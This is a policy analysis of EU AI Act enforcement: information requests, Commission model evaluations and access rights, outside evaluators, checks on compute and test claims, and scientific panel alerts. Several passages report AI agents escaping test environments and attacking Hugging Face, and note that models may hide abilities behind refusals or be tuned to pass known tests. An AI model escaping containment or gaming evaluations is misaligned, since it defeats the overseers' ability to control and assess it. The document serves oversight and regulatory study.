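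If a company can't follow what its models are doing, it may miss the next breach, and its incident reports and monitoring data become less reliable. Companies are much better placed than the Office to know whether this is happening, because they can compare a new model with earlier ones before anyone outside has access to it.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already sent the Commission incident reports, but Virkkunen said the reports didn't give it a full picture. She said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she added that companies, not only these two, sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

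The published accounts don't make clear whether the November questions were a formal request under Article 91. Virkkunen called them specific questions that followed up on the earlier request. The distinction matters because the fine for misleading information applies to formal requests.

### What the answers have led to

Virkkunen said that by 9 November all the companies had answered the August safety questions and the Office was analysing their replies. The Commission has not published the answers, its deadline for them, or any assessment of whether they were complete. By late November, there was also no public sign of how OpenAI and Anthropic had answered the second set of questions.

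Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of the report, the two companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent requests. Her publication had not verified the report.

"Investigating" seems to be meant loosely here. Almost four weeks later, Virkkunen told ECO and the other outlets that requests for information always come first and that it was also possible to open investigations, so the Commission had probably not opened formal proceedings against the two companies by then.

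Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The agents escaped during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If the exemption applies, a company could argue that details of the tests aren't "necessary" for assessing its compliance and refuse to hand them over.

The argument is weaker if the model was already on the market when the company tested it. Even for an unreleased model, the Commission could reply that an insecure test environment is evidence of how well the company protects its other models, which Article 55 requires it to secure adequately. The Commission would have had to defend its reading of the Act if a company had refused to answer the August questions, but every company answered them.

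### Detail the Office can't get elsewhere

A Model Report covers one model or a few related ones, and an incident report covers one event. A request for information can cover a whole company over several months. The Commission can also send the same questions to ten companies and compare their answers. If nine keep their test environments disconnected from the internet and the tenth doesn't, the Office has found a problem it might have missed by reading only the tenth company's documents.

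The main weakness is that the Commission has to know what to ask. In August it asked about test environments, a few weeks after agents had escaped from such environments. Article 91 would have let it ask the same questions before the escapes, though it had no power to compel answers until August. But a regulator that had never heard of such an escape would have been less likely to ask.

Broad questions partly solve this problem, because the Office can ask how many incidents a company has had without knowing about any particular one. But the company can report only the incidents it has noticed. If it counts three breaches and its monitoring missed a fourth, it will truthfully answer "three". The Commission could fine it for that answer only by showing that it was negligent, and would first have to learn about the fourth breach from someone else.

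The Office also needs a way to check whether answers are true. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, say that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies say, such as claims about compute and evaluation results. The Office can already check some answers against each other or against reports from outside testers and victims. To check a test result that only the company has seen, it would need access to the model.

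In June, Virkkunen said that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If all 40 only read the safety answers, there would be about four people for each company. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

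### Are requests too slow?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in mid-July. The Office sent its first requests for information about six weeks later. Eleven weeks after that, it was still analysing the answers and had just sent more questions, because it didn't know how many incidents there had been. A developer can train and release a new model in that time. Formal requests are too slow when a model is actively causing harm.

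Some of the delay occurred because the Commission couldn't send a binding request before 2 August, which won't happen again. The better argument for requests is that they prepare for stronger action. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, and then require changes or impose fines. If the Commission skipped the questions, a company could object that it never had the chance to explain.

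The Commission has the procedures it needs for these steps. An implementing act that took effect on 10 August, about two weeks before the first requests, covers how the Commission obtains access to models and runs proceedings that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The signatories of the open letter want the Commission to take all of these steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

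So far, companies have reason to take a request for information seriously only if they believe the Commission will respond to a poor answer with an evaluation or a fine. By late November, the Commission had not announced either.

The Commission could also send requests before a model is released. Article 91 doesn't expressly limit requests to models already on the market, and the Commission should hear of the largest models around the start of training. It could then ask which dangerous capabilities the company plans to test for, who outside the company will do the testing, and how much time they will have. The company might invoke the exemption for research, but if it answered, the AI Office could object to a weak testing plan while there was still time to change it. No known request has asked about a particular model before its release.

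## Tests by the Commission and by outside evaluators

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission test a general-purpose AI model instead of relying on what its provider reports. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, but by early December there was no public sign that it had opened an evaluation. An EU agency had tested some very capable models by then, but only because the companies agreed.

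### When the Commission can test a model

The AI Office can evaluate a model on either of two grounds:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the answers to a request for information are insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel

The first ground covers any general-purpose model, but the Office has to ask the provider for information before testing. If a company answers that its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with malware but sends no data to support the figure, the Office could then test the filter. The second ground covers only models with systemic risk, and the Office can investigate without first requesting information or receiving an alert.

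On either ground, the Office must consult the AI Board before it starts an evaluation. The Board can't veto the evaluation, but consulting it could cause a delay. According to Uuk, the Board met on 18 November and expected to meet again in early March, so a consultation that waited for the next meeting could take more than three months. The Office could presumably consult the members in writing instead.

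Before asking for access, the Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. The request must include the Commission's reasons and much the same details as a request for information.

### What access the Commission can demand

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how evaluations work. In its decision requesting access, the Commission must specify the technical means, the components it wants to examine and the time limit. The regulation lists several kinds of access.

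| Kind of access | Example of what evaluators could do |
|---|---|
| Application programming interface (API), the connection through which other software uses a model | Send thousands of test questions and score the answers |
| Internal access | Test versions and tools that the company doesn't offer to customers |
| Model weights (the parameters the model learned in training) | Train the model further to see how easily its safeguards come off |
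| Source code | Read how the filters and monitoring work |
| Infrastructure that hosts the model | Check whether protections against theft are in place |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state during use | Pause an agent halfway through a task and alter its notes |

The Commission can ask for as much access to a model as the company's own employees have, and the regulation doesn't cap access at that level. This matters because the public version of a model often refuses dangerous requests, so evaluators who can use only that version may be unable to tell whether the model lacks an ability or is just refusing to show it. Limited access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, for instance if evaluators can't find out that it had memorised the answers to their test.

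The Commission can also set minimum technical requirements, including how fast the model must respond. Without a speed requirement, a company could grant access but make a test impractical by limiting the model's speed. For example, a test with 1,000 tasks and 100 attempts at each needs 100,000 runs, which would take about a week at 10 runs a minute but more than two months at one run a minute.

The regulation also allows the Commission to require a company to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as this is necessary to keep the test confidential and sound. A company that can read the Office's questions could train its model to refuse those particular questions, which would improve its results on the next test without making it any safer. But companies also use such logs to detect misuse and theft, so they have a legitimate reason to keep them on.

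The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. For example, the Commission would struggle to justify taking a model's weights to find out whether a training summary is missing. Before the deadline expires, a company can ask for more time, but it has to give reasons, and the Commission considers whether an extension would harm the investigation.

### Who can carry out the tests

The Office's own staff can run an evaluation, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to run it. The Commission can find them through a public call, keep a standing list, buy their services under the EU's procurement rules, or appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

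When the European Commission judges whether experts are independent, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with a provider. It must also consider their contracts with that provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months. If Google hired an organisation in March 2027 and the Commission wanted that organisation to test an OpenAI model in October, the Commission would have to consider the Google contract.

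The contract wouldn't automatically disqualify the organisation. This flexibility is sensible because evaluators often gain experience with frontier models by working with the companies that develop them. A strict ban could leave the Commission with independent experts who have never tested such a model. But the flexibility also lets companies dispute almost any appointment.

A company can raise its objections with the Commission but can't veto an expert. The Commission may end an appointment if the company's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" shows that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential, and maintain security procedures throughout their appointment.

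### Keeping a model off the market

Article 5(3) of the regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. These can include preventing a company from making a model available. The Commission can order them only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it has evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act.

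Suppose an employee tells the Office that a company will release a model next week without assessing whether it can carry out cyberattacks. If the missing assessment breaches Article 55 and the danger is serious, the Commission could order the company to hold the release without first evaluating the model. But if the company had complied with the Act, the Commission would have no breach on which to base the order, even if the model was dangerous.

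The power to impose interim measures is the closest the Commission comes to being able to stop a release, and it may be open to challenge. The regulation that sets out this power is based on two provisions of the Act that let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in fines. The Act's articles on supervising models allow the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but they don't mention interim measures. A company could argue that the Commission gave itself a new power in a regulation meant only for procedure. The Commission could reply that interim measures only bring forward a restriction that the Act already allows.

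The procedure for fines is slower. A company has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. A request for access to a model restarts that period, though the total normally can't exceed ten years.

### Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber

The Commission had none of these powers when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic gave access to about 40 partner organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also got access.

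In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, welcomed the offer but said it was undecided whether the AI Office, its parent department or the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA would use the model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had by then held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos but had not yet discussed access. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, Regnier didn't answer directly.

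That month, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen asking that ENISA be able to use Mythos. The Parliament's internal market committee also invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*.

In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to the model, after EU officials had met the company's managers in San Francisco. CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* reports that on 1 June the Commission welcomed developments on "potential future access". The two sides still had to agree on terms, including what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems when ENISA used the model.

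Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of argument over the type and scope of ENISA's access. The EU also needed approval from the US government, which had at first opposed sharing the model with other governments, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*, which relays a CNBC report. The White House restricted foreign access to Mythos for a time, then eased the restrictions.

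On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Regnier said in AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) that the agency had also received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. ENISA got Astra about a week after its launch, according to Clubic, but got Mythos 5 five months after the first Mythos announcement. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by then, but ENISA didn't get that version. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the UK's institute didn't get it either.

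The UK's institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, yet it tested Mythos months before any EU body did. This suggests that a good working relationship with a company can matter more than legal powers. But the institute was excluded from Mythos 5.1, which suggests that a company can end voluntary access when it releases a new version. StartupCafe reports that the Trump administration reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let US authorities evaluate models before public release. The Commission has announced no comparable arrangement.

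ENISA's tests are also not evaluations under Article 92. ENISA is not part of the AI Office, and Regnier credited the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which suggests an agreement rather than a formal decision. Clubic describes the tests as one of the first uses of a power in Article 55, but that article sets out providers' duties. ENISA's findings could still help the Office if the terms of access allow ENISA to share them.

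### Why no evaluation has begun

After 2 August the Commission could in principle have stopped negotiating and ordered Anthropic to give it access. It may have had good reason not to, because an order could have forced Anthropic to choose between EU law and White House restrictions. Anthropic could also have argued that it had not placed Mythos on the EU market.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can evaluate models before release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that it can. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation centered on placing products on the market (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission holds that providers' duties last from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired.

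The Commission may next open a formal case without testing a model. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

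The Commission can open proceedings without evaluating a model first. In this case it would probably learn more from logs and internal records than from a new test of the model, because the incidents raise the question of how the companies secured their test environments. An evaluation would be more useful if the Commission doubted a company's claim about what its model can do.

### Staff, contractors and a safe place to test

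Running a model on the Commission's own computers would keep the company from watching the tests, but the Commission would then have to protect the model from theft. The weights of a model with 200 billion parameters take up 400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so they fit on a portable drive. When a journalist asked in May how the Commission would secure any access it received, Regnier gave no specifics, according to The Decoder.

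The German trade news site etailment, citing Heise, reported that in September the Commission was building its own secure test environments for the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission declined to give details. Without such an environment, the Office can still test a model on the company's computers, but it has to trust the company to provide the right version and keep logging disabled.

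The Office also needs people who can design the tests. The 40 AI safety staff Virkkunen cited in June include people who read reports and handle legal questions. The Commission doesn't appear to have published how many can run evaluations. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers but needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately.

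Contractors can give the Office access to specialists it couldn't easily hire, such as experts in biological weapons. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about EUR 9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, including developing evaluations for the main systemic risks and software for testing agents. The Office still needs enough expertise of its own to judge whether a contractor's tests are any good.

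The Office has also brought together a network of evaluation experts from research institutions, industry and public bodies to improve testing methods. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, reported that the network reviewed outside evaluations at a workshop to inform the rules the Commission adopted the following year.

In a letter before a meeting of EU leaders in November, Finland and Estonia called for an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, which relays a Politico report. In October, Hungary had proposed a team of independent evaluators whom the EU would vet and security-clear in advance. Vetting can take months, so doing it beforehand would let the Office start testing sooner in an emergency.

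### Evaluators hired by the companies

Until the Commission runs its own tests, most of what it learns from outsiders' tests will come from evaluators that companies choose in order to comply with the Code of Practice. An evaluator that wants to be hired again may hesitate to publish bad results, and a company can look for a lenient one.

The AI Office is working on a system for scoring outside evaluators. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a summary published in October, evaluators should know the subject, have the skills to test for systemic risks, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

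These aims can conflict. For example, an organisation might have excellent biologists but receive most of its income from one developer. It would score well on expertise and badly on financial independence, so the scoring rules need to specify whether expertise can make up for a lack of financial independence. Workshop participants were mostly positive but raised concerns, and they suggested clarifications to the scoring and to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office says its views may change as the field develops.

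A published score would make it harder for a company to hire a weak evaluator and present the result as independent confirmation, but it wouldn't ensure that a good evaluator gets enough time or access. The Code calls for appropriate access without specifying what that means, so a highly rated evaluator could still have to work with a restricted version of the model.

### Evaluators inside the company

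Embedded evaluation would address the problem of access by giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, the AI Office invited experts to propose how this could work and announced an online workshop for January 2027.

An ordinary outside evaluator usually receives a nearly finished model for a limited time. An embedded evaluator could compare versions during training, or see from internal logs that an agent had tried to leave its test environment. The Office's questions for the workshop include whether evaluators should see training data, incident records and models that the company uses only internally, and whether the company should tell them about new training methods in advance.

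If evaluators could pass such findings to the Office, it could learn about a dangerous ability months before release. But the Office hasn't proposed that evaluators report to it directly. It has asked what they should be allowed to publish, when a company could redact or delay a report, and whether the report should indicate what is missing. If a company could delay every report until after launch, having evaluators inside the company wouldn't help the public learn anything earlier.

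Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for a year may also become reluctant to criticise them, or hope for a job at the company. The Office therefore asks whether individual evaluators should rotate and have cooling-off periods. The drawback of rotation is that a new evaluator has to learn how the company works before noticing that something is wrong.

At a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December, Hungary called for an international agreement on AI safety. According to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, Hungary had earlier proposed placing external evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models. The Code does not require companies to accept evaluators in their laboratories. Martino Lena describes the Hungarian plan as one for EU safety teams. If those teams worked for the EU, the plan would go further than the Office's workshop.

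### Checking compute figures and test results

According to Uuk, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, joined November's open letter asking the EU to verify providers' claims about compute and test results. CeSIA, one of the three organisations behind the letter, had written to the Commission's president with six other organisations on 9 July, urging the Commission to use its coming powers, according to CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures*.

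Access to the weights would let the Office check the number of parameters used in a compute estimate, but not the number of training tokens. If the provider of the model with 200 billion parameters claimed to have trained it on 6 trillion tokens instead of the actual 10 trillion, the estimate would fall from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to 7.2 × 10^24, below the threshold for notification.

For that it would need the training records. If these showed that the model processed 16 million tokens per training step and took 625,000 steps, the total would be

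16,000,000 × 625,000 = 10 trillion tokens

The Office could compare this with the number of chips the company used, how long it used them, and its bills for computing time. A company would find it difficult to falsify all of these consistently. But the Office can't enter a company's premises to look for missing training records, so a company could leave out a whole round of reinforcement learning and supply consistent records for everything else.

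Test results are easier to check, because the Office can repeat the test if it has access to the same version of the model. A different result doesn't prove that the company lied. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. If the Office allows 20 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A company that reported 5% and an evaluator who reported 64% could both be right about the same model. To judge the danger, the Office would have to decide how many attempts a real attacker could make and whether the attacker would have better tools than the company's testers had.

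## Alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Act's scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and can formally warn it about a particular model. Once the Office has a complete warning, called a qualified alert, it must decide within two weeks whether to act. The panel can base an alert on anything its members know, including what they hear from other researchers, so it could in principle find a dangerous model that no company has reported. By early December 2026, no qualified alert was publicly known.

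### Who sits on the panel

The Commission accepted applications to the panel from June to September 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members serve renewable two-year terms. Most work at universities, and the rest work for public-sector bodies, independent research organisations or civil society groups. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

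The Commission had hoped to use the panel much earlier. In *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models between August 2025 and August 2026, when it couldn't yet compel companies to answer. The panel didn't exist for the first ten months of that period.

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience. It also required expertise in at least one of eight areas, including evaluating models, cyberattacks, protecting models from theft, and measuring training compute.

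*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up the panel, also contains nationality quotas. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), count the same as EU countries under these quotas. The table compares the quotas with the European Commission's November 2026 list of members.

| | Quota | Members listed |
|---|---|---|
| Total | At most 60 | 60 |
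| Nationals of EU and EEA countries | At least four-fifths, or 48 | 49 |
| Nationals of other countries | At most 12 | 11 |
| Nationals of each EU or EEA country | One to three | One to three, but none from Liechtenstein |

The Commission could exclude a country that had no suitable applicant, or if including one would leave a gap in the panel's expertise. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have the maximum of three members. The 11 members from elsewhere include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and people from the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Egypt.

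A member counts towards the quota of the country whose nationality they hold, wherever they work. According to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI*, only one of the three Italians works in Italy, and the others are at Oxford and Cambridge. The only Greek member directs an institute in England, according to the University of Essex's *Essex professor chosen for AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026).

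### Independence from companies and from the Commission

The call for applications bars members from working for, or having a contract with, any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their term. The Regulation bars only relationships that "could affect their independence", which leaves some room for harmless contracts. The difference matters because thousands of companies sell AI systems. Under the call's stricter rule, a professor who advises a small company that sells scheduling software with AI in it would have to choose between the contract and the panel.

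Past ties to AI companies don't disqualify applicants, so someone who left OpenAI in August 2025 could have applied in September. Applicants had to declare their jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and research funding from the previous five years, along with current investments and relevant interests of close family members. The Commission publishes the declarations.

The parliamentary adviser Kai Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, considers panel members' ties to companies acceptable if enough members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. He points out that many of the best people in the field have had research grants or testing contracts from companies. His view seems right, because someone who has tested models for a developer knows where problems tend to turn up, and 30 other members have to agree before that person's suspicion becomes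 an alert.

The panel is not fully separate from the Commission, which selects its members, formally appoints its chair and can dismiss experts who no longer meet the conditions for membership. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre jointly run the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure before the panel can adopt them.

This closeness could be awkward, since an alert may imply that the Office has missed something. But the Act forbids panel members from taking instructions from anyone, and the Regulation gives the Office no veto over an alert the panel has approved.

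Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported in August that Alessandro Abate, one of the panel's three Italian members, had become Lead Scientific Adviser, apparently to the AI Office, but the Commission still listed him on the panel in November. If he holds both posts, he can vote on whether to send an alert and then advise the Office on how to answer it. The obvious solution would be for him to abstain from those votes.

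### Two grounds for an alert

According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect either of two things:

- a general-purpose AI model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level"
- a general-purpose AI model meets the conditions in Article 51, which define a model with systemic risk

The first ground is that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU as a whole. The panel might find, for example, that a widely used model gives working instructions for attacking power station control systems. The model doesn't have to be above the compute threshold, and nobody has to have been harmed yet. A general worry that models are becoming too capable wouldn't be concrete enough, and a fault in one Danish company's chatbot probably wouldn't affect the whole EU.

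The second ground concerns the model's legal status. The panel can argue that a model has crossed the compute threshold, or that the Commission should designate a model below it. The panel doesn't need to show that the model is dangerous.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. The panel doesn't need proof, which is often available only inside the company. The alert must still give the relevant facts, the reasons for sending it and the provider's point of contact. That contact is easy to find for Google but may be hard to find for a small group that uploads a model under a pseudonym.

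Both grounds apply only to general-purpose models, so an alert about the protein model ESM3 would face the same legal objection as a designation.

### How an alert reaches the Office

An alert goes through the following steps under the Regulation:

1. One or more members decide to prepare an alert. They can do so at any time and don't need the Office's permission.
2. If they want evidence from outsiders, at least three members can ask the chair to request a hearing.
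3. The panel votes. At least a simple majority of all members must approve the alert, so 31 of the 60.
4. The panel sends the alert and its evidence through a secure interface, where it can also correct or withdraw the alert later.
5. The Office decides within two weeks of receiving the complete alert whether to act or close it.
6. If the Office wants to act, it first informs the AI Board. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors to advise the Commission.

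The Commission must publish the participants and conclusions of a hearing. A hearing about one company's model would therefore reveal the panel's suspicion, perhaps before the panel had voted. Members who want to keep an alert confidential will probably skip the hearing.

An alert needs a majority of all members, not just of those voting, so ignoring the email has the same effect as voting against. If 30 members voted in favour and 10 against, the alert would fail despite having three-quarters of the votes.

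A silence procedure could reverse this, because a proposal then passes unless enough members object by a deadline. The Regulation requires the panel's rules of procedure to cover voting by silence, but it doesn't specify whether the panel can approve an alert that way. The Commission must publish these rules, but its web page on the panel didn't mention them in November, so outsiders can't tell which kind of vote applies to alerts.

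The high threshold protects companies from an alert based on one member's hunch or grudge. But a regulator could check a confidential warning before anyone suffered harm, so waiting for 31 people to be convinced may be too cautious. The panel can't lower the number in its own rules because the Regulation sets it as a minimum.

### The two-week limit

The two weeks start when the Office receives the complete alert. The Office can ask the panel for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert then doesn't count as complete until the panel has answered.

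Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March 2027, and a week later two panel members notice that it is good at finding ways into hospital networks. They write an alert, which the panel approves and sends on 22 March. The Office has until 5 April to decide. On 2 April it asks how the members tested the model, and they answer on 16 April, which moves the deadline to 30 April, two months after the release. If the Office asked another question on 29 April and received the answer on 13 May, it would have until 27 May.

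The Office may have good reasons to ask questions, since busy academics writing an alert in two weeks could easily leave out which version of the model they used. But the Regulation doesn't limit how often the Office can ask, or require that its questions be important. It also doesn't specify whether the panel has to vote again if an answer changes the alert. If it has to, each question could add a week or two.

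The Office decides only whether to start using its powers. It would often begin with a request for information, and the company may have weeks to reply, so the model may remain unchanged for weeks even after a prompt decision.

The Office can also close an alert, even one backed by 31 scientists. The Regulation does not require it to give reasons or report regularly to the AI Board on these decisions. The Office must do both when it refuses a panel request for help in obtaining company documents.

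The Office could take all the same steps without an alert, so an alert's main legal effect is the deadline. The Office can ignore a newspaper article about a risky model, but it has to either act on an alert or formally close it. Having closed an alert would also be uncomfortable for the Office if the model later caused harm, because dozens of experts would know that they had warned the Office.

### What the panel can see

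The Regulation doesn't give panel members automatic access to the notifications and risk reports that companies send to the Office. If they need information from a company, they have to ask the Commission to request it.

Only a rapporteur can make this request, and at least a third of the members, 20 of 60, must authorise it. The rapporteur has to show that the panel can't do its task without the information and isn't asking for more than it needs. The Office then has two weeks to decide, and here too it can restart that period by asking questions. It must consider the company's trade secrets and can refuse the request.

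If the Office agrees, the Commission can send the company a formal request. The rapporteur must promise to use the company's answer only for the stated purpose and explain how the panel will keep it safe. The Office can still withhold the answer if it foresees a security risk. Otherwise, the rapporteur and the contributors get access to it for a limited time.

This procedure fits badly with alerts, for three reasons.

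Members can start an alert on their own, but the Commission or the secretariat appoints the rapporteur. A group of members with a suspicion may therefore need the AI Office's cooperation before they can start collecting the 20 authorisations.

The low standard for alerts can also work against the panel. An alert requires only a reason to suspect a risk, so the Office could answer that the members already have enough to send one without the company's documents. The members would then have to choose between sending a weak alert and sending none.

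The third problem is that an alert needs 31 votes, but only a rapporteur and two contributors may have read the company's test results. The three can't show the results to other members, so at least 28 members would have to vote for the alert without having seen the evidence. They could rely on their colleagues' judgement, but scientists may not like signing a warning based on data they aren't allowed to read.

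The rules on access help protect sensitive information. If all 60 members could download a frontier developer's security reports, copies would sit on computers at dozens of institutions in many countries, and companies would have a good argument for telling the Office less. A reasonable compromise would be to let every member read a short summary of the evidence on a secure system before voting. The Commission might have to amend the Regulation first, because its limits apply to the information itself and so could cover a summary.

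For now, the panel will probably base most alerts on public information and its members' own tests, and leave the Office to get the company's documents afterwards.

### Members aren't paid to raise the alarm

The Commission pays panel members when they act as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested. It also reimburses travel costs. Members appear to be unpaid for work on alerts they start themselves, because the Office hasn't requested it. The panel's rules of procedure are unlikely to change this, because the Regulation already specifies who gets paid.

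Preparing a good alert could take weeks. The members might have to write a set of hacking tasks, run a model on them many times, rule out other explanations and persuade 30 colleagues. Meanwhile, the Office might be offering the same people paid work on evaluation methods, and national authorities can ask for the panel's help as well. A determined member can still prepare an alert, and academics already review one another's papers without pay. But the arrangement makes members more likely to spend their time on questions the Office has already thought of, when an independent panel is most useful for raising new ones.

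The Office could commission a few panel members to look for risky models and let them choose which ones to examine. This would count as a requested task, so the Commission could pay for it under the existing rules. Paying a fee for each alert would be a poor alternative because it would reward weak alerts.

### The panel's first six months

The panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen on 9 October 2026. The members discussed recent incidents in which companies had lost control of models, how far people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The Commission already knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face almost three months earlier.

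After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the Office's November requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission calls these "requests for information", the term for formal demands under Article 91. This suggests that misleading answers could lead to a fine, though the Commission doesn't cite the article.

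The Commission doesn't mention a vote of 20 members or an alert in connection with these questions. The panel seems to have just advised the Office on what to ask, and its questions reached the companies four weeks after the meeting. When the Office already knows about a problem, advising it this way is easier than issuing an alert and probably no slower, but it works only as long as the Office wants the advice.

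In mid-November, Ó hÉigeartaigh presented the panel to the AI Board (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026). He and Moës also spoke to the Act's advisory forum, according to Uuk.

The panel's second regular meeting took place on 23 November in Brussels and online, and was the first at which members met in person. In the morning, the Office told them about its first enforcement actions and the subjects on which it wanted scientific advice. It also invited them to suggest topics of their own. In the afternoon, the members discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas:

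- evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

The last four match the risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice's safety chapter must assess. This suits a panel that will help the Office judge companies' reports. The panel's legal tasks also include advice on classification, but the list has no separate item for finding models that companies haven't reported or for deciding which smaller models should be designated. The members could still cover these subjects under evaluations or propose them as topics.

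Almost six months after their appointment, the panel's members were still defining their work. This pace isn't unreasonable for part-time advisers, but in the same six months OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with a newer version.

The Commission's accounts of the panel's work don't mention a qualified alert. The Regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but that requirement doesn't mention alerts, so the panel may have sent one confidentially. It seems more likely that the panel hadn't sent any, because its members were still deciding what to work on in late November.

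### Do the national quotas weaken the panel?

Zenner criticised the quotas in October 2025, while the Commission was still choosing the members. He writes that EU governments, whose approval the Commission needed for the Regulation, pressed for the quotas. He doubts that small countries such as Malta and Cyprus all have someone ready to deal with the most advanced AI. In his view, earlier European expert groups had too many generalists who knew policy discussions better than the technology. He wanted the Commission to use the exception in the rules and choose leading specialists, including independent evaluators and people in their twenties and thirties.

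The Commission found someone from each of the 27 member states, including Malta and Cyprus. Sixteen members are the only ones from their country, which gives a rough idea of how much the quotas could have affected the selection. Without the minimum of one per country, the Commission could have given at most those 16 places to others. It would surely have kept some of the 16, such as Ireland's Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom his colleagues nominated as chair.

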